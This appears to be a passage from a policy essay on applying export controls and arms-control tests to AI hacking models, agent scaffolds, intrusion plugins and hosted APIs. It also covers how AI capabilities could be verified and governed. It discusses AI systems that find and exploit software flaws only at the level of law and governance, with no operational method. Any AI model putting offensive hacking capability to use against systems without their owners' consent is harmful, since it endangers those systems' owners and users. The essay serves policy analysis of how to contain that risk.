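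Companies can also move spyware work to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, as FinFisher's maker reportedly did after the 2013 agreement. Other companies stayed and complied, and one producer of network surveillance systems thought licensing could bring political support from its government. Bromley and Maletta found 43 spyware makers in 18 countries, more than half of them in India, Israel and Italy. Israel has 11, the most of any country, and is not a member of the Arrangement. Korzak notes that Israel has adopted similar controls, but weaker ones for intrusion software.

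Governments have not settled how export rules apply to cloud services, where a company keeps its spyware on its own servers and lets a foreign customer operate it remotely. In 2015, Germany added controls on technical support for surveillance tools that companies had already exported, and these controls could cover some of these services.

The United States seems to have had more effect by acting against particular companies. In November 2021 it put the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American goods or technology. It added companies in the Intellexa group in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions on the group's members in 2024. Bromley and Maletta write that observers widely credit American controls and sanctions with a significant effect on these companies, though limits on government purchases of spyware and visa restrictions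 also contributed. Moussouris had suggested sanctions on misbehaving countries, rather than companies, in Axios' *When governments turn spyware on citizens* (2018), because export controls on software were hard to apply "with surgical precision".

Measures against a named company avoid the need to define its software. But they come after the harm, and the people involved can start again under another name. The control list entry applies to a new company from its first sale.

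### AI systems that find and exploit flaws

In 2014, before large language models existed, Bratus and colleagues warned that the export control entries would cover research on automatically generating attack code. Scientists use this research to work out which software flaws most need fixing, and AI models can now do much of it.

The June 2026 order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models revived the argument, although Commerce relied on other powers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for security researchers from the group disclose.io, compared the order with the 2015 draft. It said researchers won a workable exemption from the earlier controls by arguing for it in public, whereas the 2026 order took effect immediately, with no published technical threshold. Moussouris backed an open letter against the order, arguing that asking an AI to fix code is defensive and that no rule can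 cleanly separate it from attack. SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026) said the government had put automated flaw-finding in the same regulatory category as weapons systems. That overstates the order, which named two models and created no category for software that finds flaws.

Under the BIS guidance, an AI tool that only finds flaws would probably need no licence, like a scanner. A scaffold designed to launch intrusion software and direct it on other people's machines could fall under the software entry. A model is harder to classify. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to find and test exploitable flaws, so a regulator could argue that it is software "modified" to generate intrusion software. OpenAI could answer that it made the model for defenders, but the makers of testing toolkits can say the same, and BIS still lists some of those toolkits.

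The argument is much weaker for general-purpose models. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains that a control on technology covers only information "required" for a listed item's controlled features. He says basic machine-learning algorithms mostly fail this test because they have many uses. Trained models and datasets can meet it if their makers prepared them for a narrow purpose. Software in the public domain is generally exempt, which would exclude many open-weight models even if they are very good at hacking.

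Brockmann suggests adding entries to control lists for particular sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition. Adding entries through the Wassenaar Arrangement has become harder since Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022, because all members must agree to any change. In September 2025 the EU for the first time listed items that the international regimes had not adopted, which gives it a way to act alone.

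A new entry might still not cover AI used through a web service, which is how most people use it. BIS's FAQs state that running testing software for a foreign client from a server in the United States is not an export. An American company could therefore offer an attack agent that meets the list's terms as a web service and sell access abroad without sending anyone the listed software.

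## Which arms-control tests carry over to AI

An American company can sell foreign customers the use of an attack agent without exporting it, because export rules assume that a controlled item travels to the buyer. Other arms-control rules rest on other assumptions, for example that a missile is too big to hide, or that a product's design reveals its maker's purpose. To see which of these still hold for AI, it helps to try the main tests on the same four products:

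- a model that can find and exploit software flaws, like the one behind Claude Mythos 5
- a general-purpose scaffold, like the Codex program on the engineer's laptop
- a plugin that its author wrote only for breaking into computers
- a hosted API that sells access to the model

### Five tests on four products

These tests were not written with AI agents in mind, so the answers in the table are inferences from the tests' wording and from how the products work.

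| Test | Hacking model | General scaffold | Intrusion plugin | Hosted API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability: can someone detach it from the rest? | Yes | Yes | Yes | The provider can, the customer can't |
| Special design: did its makers build it for attack? | Arguable | No | Yes | No |
| Capability threshold: can it do enough to matter? | Yes, in a good scaffold | Not by itself | Seldom by itself | Depends on the customer's filters |
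| Counting: can a foreign government see how many exist? | No | No | No | No, but it can count chips |
| End use: does a planned attack bring it under control? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the provider sees some of the evidence |

The *Treaty of Tlatelolco* excludes a carrier from its definition of a nuclear weapon if the carrier can be separated from the bomb. Scaffolds and plugins are easy to separate from a model. The Codex program, for example, works with any model behind a compatible interface. A treaty on dangerous models that copied this wording would exclude nearly all the software around them.

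The hosted API is harder to classify. It resembles the cruise missile whose warhead can be removed in a workshop but not in flight. The provider can connect the API to another model in moments, as Anthropic does when it sends a flagged request to Opus, but the customer can't detach the model. From the customer's side, Tlatelolco's wording would therefore make the API part of the weapon. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) would leave the API out of its strictest category, because it puts a system there only if a buyer could remove or copy the controlled item inside. The MTCR's test suits AI better because it depends on what the buyer obtains, although a customer can still copy some of the model's ability through distillation.

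Only the plugin clearly meets the special-design test, which the Wassenaar Arrangement uses for software that launches or directs intrusion tools. Controlling the plugin would achieve little, because it is easy to rewrite and the model supplies most of the ability. A model can become good at hacking because its developer trained it to program well, in which case nobody designed it for attack. A regulator would have a stronger case that a model like GPT-6 Cyber meets the test, because OpenAI trained it to exploit flaws.

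A capability threshold avoids the question of intention, but whether a model crosses it depends on the scaffold. Suppose a regulator set the threshold at 50% on the software-engineering benchmark that the Center for AI Safety ran on the GPT-5.4 family. The largest model would exceed it in both scaffolds, but the smallest would exceed it only in Codex.

The MTCR avoids a similar problem by measuring a missile's greatest possible range, whatever range the seller advertises. The equivalent for AI would be to test each model in the best scaffold available, with the large token budgets that AISI found productive on cyber tasks. This method probably transfers better than any other in the table. But scaffolds, unlike a missile's engine, improve after the test, so the regulator would have to keep testing.

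A threshold can't be applied to a scaffold until someone chooses a model to run in it. If regulators used the strongest model, every competent scaffold would exceed the threshold. A scaffold written years earlier could exceed it as soon as a better model came out, even if nobody had changed the scaffold. The result for an API varies by customer, because Fable and Mythos share their weights but not their filters.

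*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, Mondaq, 2026) suggests a way to put a threshold for models into American law. Once officials knew which technical features worried them, the Commerce Department could publish those features under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. Every developer could then see the threshold, which the private letter to Anthropic did not allow.

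Counting does not work for any of the three pieces of software. SALT II counted silos because a satellite can see them, but nobody can see how many copies of a set of weights exist. Governments can count hardware, though, and the American rule of November 2026 applies to it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

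SALT II also counted some launchers towards its cap on multiple-warhead missiles regardless of which missiles they held. A similar rule for AI would count a data centre by the number of copies of a model that its chips could hold. A centre with 750 H100 chips would then count as about 40 copies of Kimi K3, even if it ran only weather forecasts. This is crude, but inspectors would not have to look at customers' data. Small models that run on ordinary computers would escape the count.

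An end-use rule is the only one of the five that covers the general scaffold, because it depends on what a person plans to do. Evidence of those plans is hard to get for a downloadable scaffold, because its developer never learns what most people do with it, whereas an API provider can read the requests while the work is going on.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and Definitions* says that a buyer's intention to use an item for military or civilian purposes does not by itself determine whether American military export rules apply. That makes sense for a guidance chip, since the buyer can change plans after delivery. But it would be hard on honest buyers of a hacking model, who want it to find flaws in their own systems.

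### Whether a control follows a part into a product

Most agents are built around somebody else's model, so a sixth question is whether an agent needs a licence if the model it contains needs one. On this point, American law treats military parts differently from "dual-use" parts, which have both civilian and military uses.

A part on the US Munitions List normally stays under military control after a manufacturer builds it into something else. Exporters call this the see-through rule. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule* (2025) explains that one listed part can therefore bring a whole commercial aircraft under the military rules.

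The State Department charged Boeing over exports of airliners that contained a sensor chip called the QRS-11. The chip weighed two ounces and sold for less than $2,000, according to the Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006). The Maverick missile used it for guidance, and Boeing's airliners carried it in their flight boxes. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Fined Over Export of Products With Military Uses* reports that the company shipped 94 of these jets abroad between 2000 and 2003 and later paid $15 million to settle the charges.

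Boeing's executives argued that an enemy had easier ways to get the chip than buying a $60 million jet and taking it apart. In January 2004 the government largely accepted this argument and put chips built into commercial flight boxes under the dual-use rules, though Boeing still had to pay a penalty for its earlier sales.

Under the dual-use rules, whether a foreign-made product is covered generally depends on how much of its value comes from controlled American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets the limits. If those parts account for 10% or less of the value, the American rules generally do not apply to the product anywhere. If they account for up to 25%, the rules generally apply only when the product is going to one of a few countries, such as Iran or North Korea. This de minimis rule has exceptions for which any amount counts.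 When Commerce took over regulation of the QRS-11 chip in February 2004, it excluded aircraft containing the chip from de minimis treatment, as the Federal Register notice explains. A foreign aircraft maker therefore could not avoid the rules by arguing that the chip was a tiny part of the plane.

The Bureau of Industry and Security lets one licence cover a machine exported whole, including its usual parts, unless the exporter built in a part to evade the rules.

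Commerce removed its entry for model weights in November 2026, so either rule can be applied to an agent only hypothetically. Suppose the government put a hacking model's weights on one of the lists, and a foreign firm sold an agent that customers install with those weights included. Under the see-through rule, the whole agent would need American approval, no matter how small a part of it the model was.

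Under the de minimis rule, the result would depend on price. If the weights were worth $300 and the agent sold for $1,000, the controlled share would be 30%, and American rules would apply everywhere. If the firm added accounting features and raised the price to $4,000, the share would fall to 7.5% and the rules would stop applying, even though the agent would be just as good at breaking into computers. The Commerce Department could prevent this by adding weights to the exceptions for which any amount counts.

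The rules already close part of this loophole for hardware. If the firm sold a laboratory robot with the weights installed, the percentage limits would exempt only software under the lightest controls, and the firm would have to assess separately whether the rules cover the weights. Boeing's argument would not help the firm either, because anyone who wanted the chip from an airliner had to buy the airliner, whereas a customer could copy the weights from an installed agent unless the firm had protected them well.

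If the agent reaches the model through an API instead, neither rule seems to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats an American part as incorporated if it is essential to the product, customarily sold with it and re-exported with it. A hosted model may be essential, but it stays on its provider's servers, so its share of the exported product is zero.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic worked more like a see-through rule for services. Greenberg Traurig read the restriction as potentially covering internal tools and agents that used the models but contained no part of them.

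A component's share of a product's price is a poor measure of danger, so a control on a hacking model should probably cover any product from which a buyer could extract the model's weights. This would combine the strictness of the see-through rule with the MTCR's test of whether the buyer can remove the part. Rules on access would cover an agent that only calls a hosted model. The list of controlled models would have to be short, or ordinary software companies would face the same problem as Boeing.

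### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Each nuclear warhead needs scarce uranium or plutonium, but copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Sending Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection would take about three hours. Each missile destroyed in front of inspectors under the INF Treaty left one fewer in existence, but inspectors who watched a company delete a copy of a model's weights would learn nothing about other copies.

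Missile controls can delay a country that already has a warhead, because a long-range missile takes years to develop. Building a competent scaffold for an AI model takes far less work, and the same scaffold can be used for legitimate work or for crime.

Models can also improve their own scaffolds. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold while the model inside stayed the same, and its score on a set of software-repair tasks rose from 20% to 50%. A warhead cannot build its own missile, but if a model can write a competent scaffold on request, whoever holds the payload soon has the carrier as well, and separating them in law achieves little. The exceptions are carriers that a model cannot write, such as a DNA synthesis company or a bank, which is one more reason to put duties on those services.

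Defenders also need the same models as attackers. Engineers use models to fix weaknesses in software, such as a company's invoicing system, that attackers could exploit with the same models. Governments say that nuclear warheads deter attacks, but nobody uses a warhead to repair a weakness that another warhead would exploit. A presumption of denial, which MTCR members apply to large missiles, would therefore hinder defenders much more if governments applied it to models.

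AI is easier to control than missiles in one respect. Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos within hours of the June directive, but a government cannot switch off a missile it has already sold.

The US government also kept its leverage. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that by the time Commerce lifted the order, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. A missile exporter, by contrast, loses most of its influence at delivery, though it can still withhold spare parts. The advantage of hosted access lasts only while the weights stay on the provider's servers, so a single theft could end it.

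### What writers on AI make of the nuclear comparison

Much of the interest in nuclear arms control has been in how countries check each other's compliance. In 2020 Miles Brundage and colleagues argued that outsiders need ways to verify AI developers' claims, and proposed third-party audits and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures, but that an earlier system, which concentrated on sites countries had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker concluded that governments could make checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI training about as manageable as nuclear inspections had been. They would first need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing users' secrets, and a limited inspection system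 that they could expand later.

Baker's conclusion is about training on thousands of specialised chips. A small firm that writes a scaffold and calls someone else's API does not train a model, so inspections of training would not detect it. The nuclear precedent is therefore much more useful for regulating developers of large models than for regulating agents.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are less hopeful about verification. They chose the nuclear comparison because the stakes are similar, rival superpowers have long checked on each other, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. Only the second reason bears directly on whether the methods would work for AI.

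Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors could measure physical things. Under the INF Treaty, neutron detectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable way to tell in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Research on the internal workings of neural networks does not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

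Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identify three differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, while AI is digital. And AI may advance considerably while diplomats are still negotiating. The second difference is overstated for training leading models, which needs large data centres, but it holds for copying a finished model. The speed of change is a particular problem for fixed capability thresholds.

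Fujimoto and Benz treat the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. They attribute its lack of formal verification to the mixture of governments and private companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the technology. All three conditions apply to general-purpose agents, probably more strongly than to the military systems the paper discusses. The convention may therefore be a better guide to general-purpose models than the nuclear treaties, since it restricts work according to its purpose and its history shows how hard purpose is to inspect.

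Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly to borrowing from nuclear policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that trying to stop AI from spreading would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few developers, whose failures would affect everyone. They prefer to strengthen defences where attacks happen. Their objection is strong against permanent limits on who may have a model, but weaker against a temporary restriction that gives defenders time to repair flaws.

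Some proposals would regulate what carries out an AI system's decisions, without calling it a delivery vehicle. Fujimoto and Benz cite Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who in 2024 recommended banning the use of autonomous weapons that act independently of humans. That ban would apply whichever model the weapon used. Similarly, the EU's ban on AI systems meant to make sexual images of people without their consent applies to whoever sells the finished product. Both target a harmful kind of product and do not cover general-purpose scaffolds.

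Fujimoto and Benz propose studying limits on computing power for military AI, on the untested hypothesis that computing power tracks risk more closely in military AI than elsewhere. They also want governments to agree on which parts of a system inspectors may see, such as weights, code, training data and logs. Code and logs would show how an agent turns a model's output into action, so inspectors could examine the scaffold even if the limit applied only to computing power.

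A delivery rule for hacking could follow the pattern of the bans on particular products. It might prohibit the sale of agents meant to attack live computers without their owners' permission, whichever model or scaffold the seller used. It would cover commercial sellers but not people who build such agents at home.
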